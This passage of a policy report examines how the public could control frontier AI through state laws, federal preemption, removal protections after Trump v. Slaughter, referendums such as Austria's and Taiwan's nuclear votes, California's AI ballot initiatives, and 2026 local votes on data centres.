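In both states, legislators voted to prohibit some releases, but neither prohibition became law once the bill reached the governor. Company lobbying contributed to this, as did sincere doubts about whether anyone could apply a standard of "unreasonable risk" to a new model. The surviving laws still have some value for oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which few other laws cover. It also protects employees who report dangers.

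The executive also takes part in enforcement. California's reports go to an office under the governor, and New York placed its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor nominates. The attorneys general, who can seek fines, are more independent because voters in both states elect them separately from the governor.

California may yet return to stronger controls. *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) describes recommendations that reached Newsom's office on 18 November 2026. They include limits on recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors), a power to shut down dangerous models, and auditors stationed inside companies. The post was written by a campaigner who is trying to organise calls to legislators. The campaigner's confidence that enough calls would turn the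 proposals into law is not evidence that they will pass.

### The fight over preemption

Congress could override these state rules with a federal law, which is known as preemption. Preemption has been the main dispute in Congress's work on AI since 2025. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or a judge to block these laws.

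In a March 2026 framework, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security (quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers over AI infrastructure and control over their own use of AI.

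The argument about development has some merit. A model trained in one state reaches users in all of them, and requiring fifty different tests before release would be wasteful. But California's and New York's laws were deliberately similar, and Congress had no federal standard to replace them. Overriding the state laws before passing a federal one would leave the companies with fewer duties than before.

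In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but leave laws on the use of AI in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also impose duties on frontier models, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies as the part that matters most to many developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers, including a bill Illinois had passed only weeks earlier.

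The draft would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's unit for testing models. The commerce secretary would have appointed the center's director, so the draft would have put testing under a member of the president's cabinet while also taking power from the states. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised Congress not to pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

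Obernolte, Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin followed it on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors also say it would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The stronger Senate draft that Stan described in September would override state laws too. In the same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

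### Congress after the 2026 elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a plan on AI from the first day. In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he suggests a select committee on AI with its own power and resources, and asks the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

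Van Hollen replied by proposing mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Neither committee would have authority over a release, but either could restore some of the expertise that Congress lost in 1995 if it hired technical staff as well as holding hearings.

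The work also has to be visible if the public is to control it. Schumer led the Senate's AI effort in 2023 largely through private meetings with executives and experts. Hickok and Rotenberg, who objected at the time, call this a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). They cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters named AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These results give legislators a reason to act but do not show which bill voters want.

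The new majority's size limits what it can do. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Since Trump opposes robust regulation, any strong law would probably need many Republican votes or his consent.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Even a successful bill would face a new constitutional limit. For ninety years, Congress had created commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission, and probably for most similar bodies, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026.

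The case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a wider campaign to replace officials at independent agencies with loyalists. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same commission.

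Chief Justice John Roberts started from the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which give the executive power to a single president. He reasoned that officials who carry out the law use that power on the president's behalf, and that voters can hold a president responsible for them only if the president can remove them. He concluded that Congress may not restrict their removal. The 1935 court had avoided this conclusion by treating the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts answered that the modern commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in the government's name, and he counted all of these as executive. The majority overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

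Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that independent commissions go back to 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be exempt. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protections of the bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed* describes that ruling as a narrow one about the administration's failure to let a governor argue her case before dismissing her. The Court traced the Federal Reserve's tradition to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI regulator could hardly claim a comparable one.

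The consequences extend beyond one commission. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Trump has also dismissed Democratic members of the agencies that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

A federal body that licensed frontier models would make and enforce rules for private companies, so under *Slaughter* the president could almost certainly fire its members at will, however long their terms. Roberts's reasoning makes the mandate argument for the executive a constitutional one, but it does not resolve the worry about AI-enabled coups.

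### What Congress can still build

Congress keeps several tools that do not depend on commissioners' job security. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation of members, quorum rules, voting rules that require more than a simple majority, and taking back delegated powers. For example, a five-member AI commission might need four votes to approve a release, which would normally let the minority party's members block it.

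A president could respond by dismissing those members and leaving their seats empty, and the commission would then lack the votes to act. If developers needed a licence for each release, this would stop every release, and the industry would press the president to fill the seats. Without a licence requirement, the commission's control would lapse. The research service warns that such rules can leave an agency slow or unable to act, which is a serious problem when a regulator has to respond to a dangerous model within days.

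Congress could also write more of the decision into the statute. A fixed prohibition, like the 14-day rule, leaves officials less discretion, and Congress could let companies' customers or state attorneys general enforce it in court. But Congress cannot let one chamber or a committee veto individual releases. The Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, so blocking a particular model would require a bill passed by both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

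A body that only investigates and informs faces less legal risk. The Court noted in *Slaughter* that some offices hold no executive power, and cited an earlier case in which it had allowed a commission outside the president's control to gather information but not to enforce the law. A revived Office of Technology Assessment could test frontier models, using congressional subpoenas to obtain access, and publish its findings, but it could not block a model's release.

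States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the federal Constitution and each state organises its own executive. In California, for example, several different officials appoint the board of the state's privacy agency. No state has yet given such an agency authority over frontier models, and a federal law preempting state rules on AI development could prevent them from doing so.

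## Have national and state referendums on technology held?

A referendum can take a decision away from the executive. In California, a measure that voters approve becomes law without the governor's signature, so the governor cannot veto it as he did SB 1047 in 2024. Voters in several countries have used referendums to stop nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and some of those decisions have lasted for decades. Others lapsed, or changed the law without changing what the government did.

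### Who calls the vote and who must obey it

In a popular initiative, citizens write a proposal and force a vote on it by collecting signatures. Swiss citizens need 100,000 signatures within 18 months to propose a constitutional amendment. In Italy, 500,000 voters can force a vote on repealing all or part of a law, but they cannot put a new law on the ballot. Governments and parliaments can also call referendums themselves, which lets them choose the subject and wording and avoid votes they expect to lose.

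A binding referendum result takes legal effect, while an advisory one leaves the decision with parliament. In many countries, parliament can later reverse a binding result with an ordinary law, which narrows the difference. In California, by contrast, legislators cannot change a law passed by initiative without voter approval unless the initiative allows it, as Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) explains. The people who draft an initiative there therefore also decide how hard it will be to amend.

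### Signatures and quorums

An initiative needs 546,651 valid signatures to put a statute on the California ballot (5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor) and 874,641 for a constitutional amendment. Campaigns mostly pay people to collect them. In 2024 they spent an average of $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia. At that rate, collecting enough for a statute now would cost about $8.2 million, before any advertising. Most proposals fail at this stage. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 initiatives since 1911, of which 19% reached the ballot. Voters approved 35% of those, or about 140.

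Some countries add a quorum, which can defeat a proposal that most voters support. Italy requires more than half of the electorate to take part. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, written by the Council of Europe's constitutional lawyers, gives the example of an electorate in which 48% favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% plan to abstain. If the opponents vote, turnout is 53% and the proposal passes, but if they stay at home, turnout falls to 48% and it fails. The Venice Commission therefore generally advises against quorums, though it accepts a minimum level of approval for fundamental constitutional questions.

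In 2005, opponents of a strict Italian law on fertility treatment and embryo research forced a referendum on repealing parts of it. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, who led the Italian bishops' conference, urged Catholics to abstain so that turnout would be too low for the result to count. Only about a quarter of the electorate voted, so the restrictions survived even though most of those who voted wanted to repeal them.

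Taiwan's experience shows how much a referendum's outcome can depend on the rule for passing it. The country's first six national referendums, in 2004 and 2008, all failed because turnout was below 50%. Legislators then replaced the turnout quorum with a requirement that "yes" votes outnumber "no" votes and equal at least a quarter of the electorate. They also cut the number of signatures needed to put a question on the ballot. In 2018, seven of ten questions passed.

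### Nuclear power and modified crops

| Vote | Question | Result | Legal force | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Whether a law allowing the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to open should take effect | 50.5% no | Binding | The plant never opened, and a nuclear ban has been in the constitution since 1999 |
| Sweden, 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power to follow | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | Advisory | Ten of twelve reactors were still running in 2010, and parliament has since allowed new ones |
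| Italy, 1987 | Whether to repeal three provisions that helped nuclear construction | 72% to 81% yes | Binding on those provisions only | The last plants closed in 1990, and none has opened since |
| Switzerland, 2005 | Whether to ban genetically modified crops from farming for five years | 55.7% yes | Binding, as a constitutional amendment | Parliament has extended the ban five times, now to the end of 2030 |
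| Italy, 2011 | Whether to repeal new rules allowing nuclear plants | 94% yes, on 55% turnout | Binding | No plant has opened, but the government approved a bill in 2025 to bring nuclear power back |
| Taiwan, 2018 | Whether to repeal the legal deadline for closing all nuclear plants by 2025 | 59.5% yes | Binding | Legislators removed the deadline, but the last reactor still closed in 2025 |
| Taiwan, 2021 | Whether to open the unfinished fourth nuclear plant | 52.8% no | Binding if it had passed | The plant remains unopened |
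| Taiwan, 2025 | Whether the Maanshan plant should keep operating once the authorities confirm that it is safe | 74.2% yes, short of the quorum | None, because it failed | Officials went on to study a restart |

Austria is the clearest case of voters overruling their government. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted a public mandate to start the finished nuclear reactor and expected to get one, according to *Before the referendum*, a history on the plant's website. His Social Democrats, the trade unions and industry supported the plant. The People's Party had withdrawn its support in 1977, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, from the House of Austrian History. Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He lost by fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, but stayed in office.

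Parliament banned nuclear power that December, but the plant's supporters tried for years to reverse the ban. The owners decided to liquidate the company in March 1985, and the plant's total cost was 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to *After the referendum*. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 then ended most of the remaining support for nuclear power. The vote kept the reactor closed long enough for opinion to change, but the margin was so small that the vote alone probably could not have produced today's consensus.

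None of the three plans on Sweden's ballot would have kept nuclear power permanently. The first two had the same main text, which allowed twelve reactors and a gradual phase-out, and the second added public ownership. The third would have closed the existing reactors within ten years. Parliament set 2010 as the final date for the phase-out but later abandoned it, and only two reactors had closed by that year. Parliament then voted 174 to 172 to allow replacements for old reactors, and in 2023 it removed the limit on the number of reactors. The advisory vote set a goal for the government that lasted a generation, but it did not force the government to meet the deadline.

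Italy's 1987 vote had more political than legal effect. Voters abolished the government's power to choose a site when local authorities failed to, payments to towns that accepted power plants, and the state electricity company's right to join nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing a plant. But the vote came eighteen months after Chernobyl, and governments treated it as a rejection of nuclear power. Silvio Berlusconi's government later tried to revive nuclear power, but voters stopped it in the 2011 referendum, three months after the Fukushima disaster.

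The Swiss government and parliament both opposed the ban on genetically modified crops, but voters in every canton approved it. The ban was due to expire in 2010, but parliament chose to keep extending it, even after a national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the crops. Farmers had little demand for them and could advertise Swiss food as free of genetic modification. The ban had also become the status quo, and ending it would have required politicians to defend an unpopular product.

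Taiwan's 2018 referendum was binding but achieved much less. Citizens who supported nuclear power forced the vote, and the legislature then deleted the 2025 deadline for closing all reactors. But the government still opposed nuclear power and let each reactor's licence expire. The last reactor, Maanshan 2, closed on 17 May 2025, and the legislature called another referendum a few days later, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*.

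In that vote, on 23 August 2025, 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no, but turnout was only 29.53%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* (2025). The proposal needed about 5 million yes votes to pass, according to Dalton's *Majority Vote For Restart Of Taiwan Reactor* (2025). The date probably mattered. The 2018 vote coincided with local elections and drew 5.9 million yes votes, but a 2019 law moved referendums to separate days. Li, Ho and Chen, in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, also blame voter fatigue after a major recall election less than a month earlier.

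After the vote failed, President Lai Ching-te said that Taiwan might reconsider nuclear power if it proved safe. In November of that year, the economics ministry approved a study by the plant's state-owned operator that found a restart feasible.

Across these cases, bans have lasted better than instructions to build or operate something. Austria's government could obey the voters by leaving a reactor switched off, while Taiwan's government would have had to renew licences, inspect old equipment and spend money on a policy it disliked. A vote to keep a frontier model off the market would be closer to the Austrian case, although a model, unlike a reactor, can be moved abroad or run on rented computers.

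### Privacy and gig work in California

In November 2020, 56% of California voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid for most of the campaign because he feared that industry lobbying would weaken the law. He had qualified an earlier privacy initiative for the 2018 ballot but withdrew it when legislators passed the law instead.

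Legislators can amend Proposition 24 by a simple majority, but only in ways that are consistent with its purpose and advance it. They can therefore strengthen privacy rights but would need another public vote to weaken them. They have used this power to pass two laws that the agency sponsored, one in 2025 requiring browsers to offer a signal that refuses the sale of personal data and one in 2026 expanding the right to have data deleted (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026, *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*).

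The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each. Each official can remove their own appointees without cause. The initiative guaranteed the agency at least $10 million a year, so the legislature cannot easily cut off its funding. But the guaranteed funding did not protect the agency from political pressure when it wrote rules on automated decisions.

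Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules giving people rights over businesses' use of automated decision-making. Work on the rules began in early 2023. Early drafts covered software that substantially helped a person to decide. Businesses and some legislators objected, and in April 2025 Governor Newsom wrote to the agency to warn about costs and unintended consequences. The board then narrowed the draft and approved it unanimously on 24 July 2025. The final version covers only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025). The rules give people the right to find out about its use in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and in some cases to opt out.

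According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties on automated decisions start a year later. That is more than six years after the vote. Many systems may also fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* (2026). The agency has been more active on older privacy rights. It reached settlements with Honda, Ford and several other companies. In July 2026 it began its first audit of an industry, covering transport, delivery and other gig platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*.

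Some of those platforms used the same ballot to pass a law of their own. A 2019 statute would have made many app-based drivers employees, with rights to a minimum wage and sick pay. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies responded with Proposition 22, which classified the drivers as independent contractors and gave them narrower benefits. The companies spent more than $200 million, about ten times as much as their opponents, and won with 59% of the vote in November 2020.

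Proposition 22 requires a seven-eighths majority in each chamber for amendments, which makes legislative change almost impossible. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024. In 2025 legislators were able to give ride-hailing drivers a right to unionise only because an appeal court had already struck out the clause that prevented it. The initiative process that protected Proposition 24 from industry lobbying also protected the companies behind Proposition 22 from the legislature.

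### The AI initiatives of 2026

By December 2025, Californians had filed five AI initiatives for the 2026 ballot. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, filed the first in October. It would have banned certain chatbots for minors and allowed people to seek damages for harm. In December, OpenAI filed a competing measure with lighter requirements, such as telling minors they were talking to an AI. Under both measures, the one with more votes would cancel the other.

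The other three dealt with companies' structure and power. A group called the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the mother of a former OpenAI employee proposed a board that could reverse a research charity's conversion into a business. Alexander Oldham filed two measures, one of which would have created an independent AI Safety Commission with power to license AI companies, audit them and block them from expanding their systems' capabilities. This measure came closer to public control of frontier AI than any other proposal in the state. State officials cleared it for signature gathering on 5 February 2026, and Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* records its withdrawal on 26 February.

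OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their measures in January. The joint version required independent audits and limits on content for minors, which the attorney general would enforce. Steyer said he would rather the legislature pass similar rules quickly (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026). Other child-safety groups objected that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly and that changing it would take two-thirds of the legislature (LAist, *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). In March, a coalition including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides should not write the rules.

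None of the five reached the voters. The California Secretary of State (2026) listed 14 measures for November, none of them about AI. The legislature passed a child-safety bill, SB 1119, and OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on 28 August to support it. Newsom signed it on 10 September. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law also requires independent audits.

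The threat of a public vote may have helped. OpenAI had lobbied against an earlier child-safety bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Both the company and the governor supported the 2026 bill. But the lawsuits and public anger over the deaths also put pressure on them, so it is uncertain how much the initiative contributed. Such bargaining is common in California, where sponsors can withdraw a measure before it goes on the ballot. Ballotpedia reported that deals between sponsors and their opponents removed six measures in June 2026. This process can produce laws quickly, but the people who can afford to threaten a vote negotiate them, and the public doesn't vote on them.

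### Money, knowledge and yes-or-no questions

Campaign spending seems more effective at defeating initiatives than at passing them, although Proposition 22 is evidence that companies can get a law passed by spending heavily. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found this pattern in *The Populist Paradox* (1999), a study of ballot measures in several American states. In 2022 online betting companies spent well over $100 million on Proposition 27, which would have legalised their business in California. Native American tribes with casinos spent heavily against it, and 82% of voters rejected it. This is only partly reassuring for AI policy, because companies would also be well placed to defeat a citizens' initiative to restrict frontier models.

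Critics also doubt that voters understand technical proposals. Klaus and colleagues report that California voters find many initiatives too complicated and often lack the information they need. They tend to look at who supports a measure, and to vote no when unsure.

Relying on endorsements can work well. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing car insurance measures. Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls and reported in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) that people who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry backed, voted much like well-informed people. But this only works when endorsements are clear. AI companies disagreed with one another over SB 1047, and a joint campaign by OpenAI and a children's charity would have been harder to interpret than the insurance industry's endorsement. Oregon has tried to inform voters better by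 having randomly chosen citizens study a measure and write a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet.

A yes-or-no question can also hide what voters want. An Austrian who voted no might have feared radiation or disliked Kreisky. Adding options does not always help. Sweden offered three plans, and parties still argued about what the result meant. Switzerland has a better method, in which parliament can put a counter-proposal beside an initiative. Citizens may approve both and say which they prefer if both pass. Ireland had a citizens' assembly study abortion before its 2018 referendum, so politicians had detailed recommendations when they wrote the question and the draft law.

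A referendum is still unsuitable for deciding whether to release a particular model. A California campaign takes about a year from filing to the vote, and by then the model may no longer be at the frontier. Voters could more plausibly set a lasting rule, such as a ban on certain capabilities, or create a body to make individual decisions. A vote on Oldham's commission would have tested whether they wanted such a body.

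## What can local votes on data centres control?

None of California's AI initiatives reached the November 2026 ballot, but voters in 41 local contests that month voted on data centres, the buildings where companies train frontier models and run them for users. Data centres are full of computer chips that need a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. Although a company can keep its training methods secret, it needs land, a power supply and, in most places, permission from a town or county to build a data centre. Local voters can therefore withhold something AI companies need, though they have no authority over the models.

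### The votes of 3 November 2026

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side that wanted restrictions won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres. The votes took place in 10 states, and more than half were in Ohio.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large centres only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
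| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Public vote on large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Rezoning or another step towards a data centre | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Advisory question | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio | Against data centres |
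| Extra review of industrial projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected |

Of the 41 measures, nine were advisory and 32 had legal force. The restrictive side won 31 of the 32 binding measures. More than half of all the measures began as citizens' petitions, and 77% of voters voted for the restrictive side, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

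Questions like these usually reach the ballot because a developer has proposed a project and opponents have organised, so the results in these towns are weak evidence about places where neither has happened. But voters also rejected all seven advisory questions that were worded in favour of data centres.

### Six legal tools

Zoning rules set what owners may build on each piece of land. When a council rezones farmland for a data centre, opponents in many states can collect signatures to force a referendum on the decision. In Wilmington, Ohio, a proposed $6 billion centre depended on rezoning four parcels. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and in November voters rejected all four rezonings. A zoning referendum stops one project on one site, and the developer can look for another nearby.

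A moratorium suspends approvals for a fixed time, often while officials write permanent rules. Maine's legislature passed a statewide one in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. According to MultiState, which tracks state policy, communities then turned to local ballot measures instead. Three Maine communities adopted their own moratoriums in November, and the governor could not veto them.

Megawatt caps ban only the data centres that use the most electricity. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, set theirs at 25 megawatts, as Trapnell reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). A bank or hospital could still build a small centre. Meta's planned site in Piqua, Ohio, could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, or 56 times the cap.

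A city can also put a ban or a cap in its charter, the basic law that its ordinary rules must follow. Edgewater, Florida, did this before any developer had a project there. In July the city council considered a public vote on a ban because of concerns about energy and water (Baker's *Edgewater could let voters decide whether to ban data centers citywide* (2026)). In September city leaders unanimously approved an ordinary ban, hoping to act before companies arrived (FOX 35 Orlando's *Edgewater approves ban on AI data centers as Orange County weighs moratorium* (2026)). Voters then added a ban to the charter. A later council could repeal the ordinary ban by itself, but changing the charter would normally require another public vote.

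Voter-approval rules give the public the final decision on each project. Janesville's rule applies to any development costing more than $450 million on a former industrial site, where a developer has proposed an $8 billion data centre. The petition needed 3,915 signatures and the clerk certified 3,927, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026). Grove City's rule covers projects that exceed 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Developers can still build under these rules if they offer terms that most voters will accept.

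Finally, voters can recall officials. The 41 measures do not include recalls, because a recall is a vote on a person.

Officials and judges can keep any of these questions off the ballot. The Ohio Supreme Court blocked a separate measure to restrict data centres in Wilmington, as Shakur reports in *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* (2026). In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre.

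### Piqua and Harwood

Meta plans to spend $1 billion on a data centre in Piqua, a city of about 20,000 residents, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). By June 2026, the city commission had approved the project and residents were preparing to take legal action, according to WHIO's *Community group planning to take legal action over Piqua data center plans* (2026). Opponents also collected signatures to recall three commissioners.

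Piqua voters removed all three city commissioners facing recall, including the mayor, and approved restrictions on data centres, according to Ali's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026). Miami County ran the recall as a separate election on 3 November, with its own ballots and check-in desks. The whole city voted on each commissioner and, on the same ballot, chose who would fill any vacant seats, as Mercer County Outlook's *Miami County to hold Special Election for Piqua Ballot Issues* (2026) explains.

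Ali and Trapnell describe those restrictions as a ban, while WHIO's *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026) describes them as limits on the size of the Meta site. Either way, Meta could argue that the new rule came too late to affect a project the commission had already approved. The recall does not cancel that approval, but it is a warning to officials elsewhere. By December, residents of Union, also in Ohio, were gathering signatures to recall several of their leaders over a data centre (WHIO, *Secretary of State responds to possible recall elections over Union data center*, 2026).

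The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an initiative that would have required extra review of industrial developments, including data centres. The initiative would not have banned anything, and it covered other industries too, so voters could oppose it without supporting data centres. A $3 billion centre was already under construction there, which may have made a new review seem pointless.

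### Projects that already had permits

Under the vested rights doctrine, American courts generally protect a developer who has obtained a valid permit and spent heavily in reliance on it. A lawsuit in Trenton, Ohio, will test how far this protection extends.

Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres, and that December it certified that the property company Prologis could build one. The planned centre would draw 250 megawatts. On 3 November 2026 about 80% of voters approved a charter amendment with a 25-megawatt cap, and nine days later Prologis sued the city. The company argues that the cap is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a project on which it has already spent more than $42 million (Giella, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, 2026). Lawyers for local taxpayers disagree (Nissley, *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*,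 2026), and residents have demanded that the city revoke the certificate. Construction was still continuing in mid-November (Knobel, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*, 2026).

The amendment had more effect on a project at an earlier stage. It blocked Trenton's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data centre, as Nissley reports in *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026).

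The timing of a local vote can affect whether it stops a data centre. In October 2025 a developer gave the village of Lordstown, Ohio, a draft site plan for four data centres. The council banned them about two weeks later and then replaced the ban with a moratorium. The developer argued that the village had to apply the law as it stood on the day the plan arrived. On 20 October 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the company had not completed the steps required before applying for a permit, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026).

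Other places follow different rules on timing. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, tightened its zoning in October 2026, but its planning commission approved a data centre on 12 November under the old rules because the developers had applied before the change.

Charter limits in Oregon, Defiance and Upper Sandusky seem to have already led at least one developer to abandon a significant project. The radio station WBNOWQCT's *Voters approve charter amendments last week that restrict data centers* (2026) attributes this claim to local officials but does not name the project, so it is hard to tell whether the vote was the only reason or whether the developer will build somewhere else.

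### Can states or Congress override local bans?

American towns get their powers from their states, so a state legislature can usually cancel a local ban, even one that a charter amendment protects from the next city council. Voters in Denton, Texas, approved a ban on fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock, in November 2014. By the following May, the state legislature had passed a law overriding it. Ohio's constitution lets cities govern themselves but does not allow their regulations to conflict with the state's general laws. The Ohio Supreme Court relied on that principle in 2015 when it stopped Munroe Falls from using its own rules to block a gas well that the state had permitted.

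An amendment to Ohio's constitution would be much harder to override. In 2026, Ohio Residents for Responsible Development proposed one that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout the state. To qualify for that November's ballot, the proposal needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, far more than any town requires.

The federal government has so far interfered less with local zoning than with state AI laws, and the White House's March 2026 framework would leave zoning alone. But it can avoid local rules by offering developers federal land, where those rules have little legal force. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

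### The Texas permit halt

In Texas, public pressure worked through the executive. On 21 September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, defeated him in November after blaming him for the speed of construction and campaigning for a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights.

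Texans had few other ways to act, because they cannot put a law on the statewide ballot themselves and their counties have almost no zoning powers. Abbott's order came six weeks before an election in which data centres were a major issue, so the campaign is the most likely explanation. However, local complaints about water and the electricity grid had been building for longer.

The order covered much larger projects than most of the local votes did. Data centres under construction in Texas include Stargate Frontier, at 1,820 megawatts, and Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt site meant mostly for Anthropic. But a governor can reverse such an order with another, so Hinojosa's moratorium would depend on her willingness to keep it. The legislative session that could pass permanent rules ends in mid-2027.

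### How much computing power is at stake?

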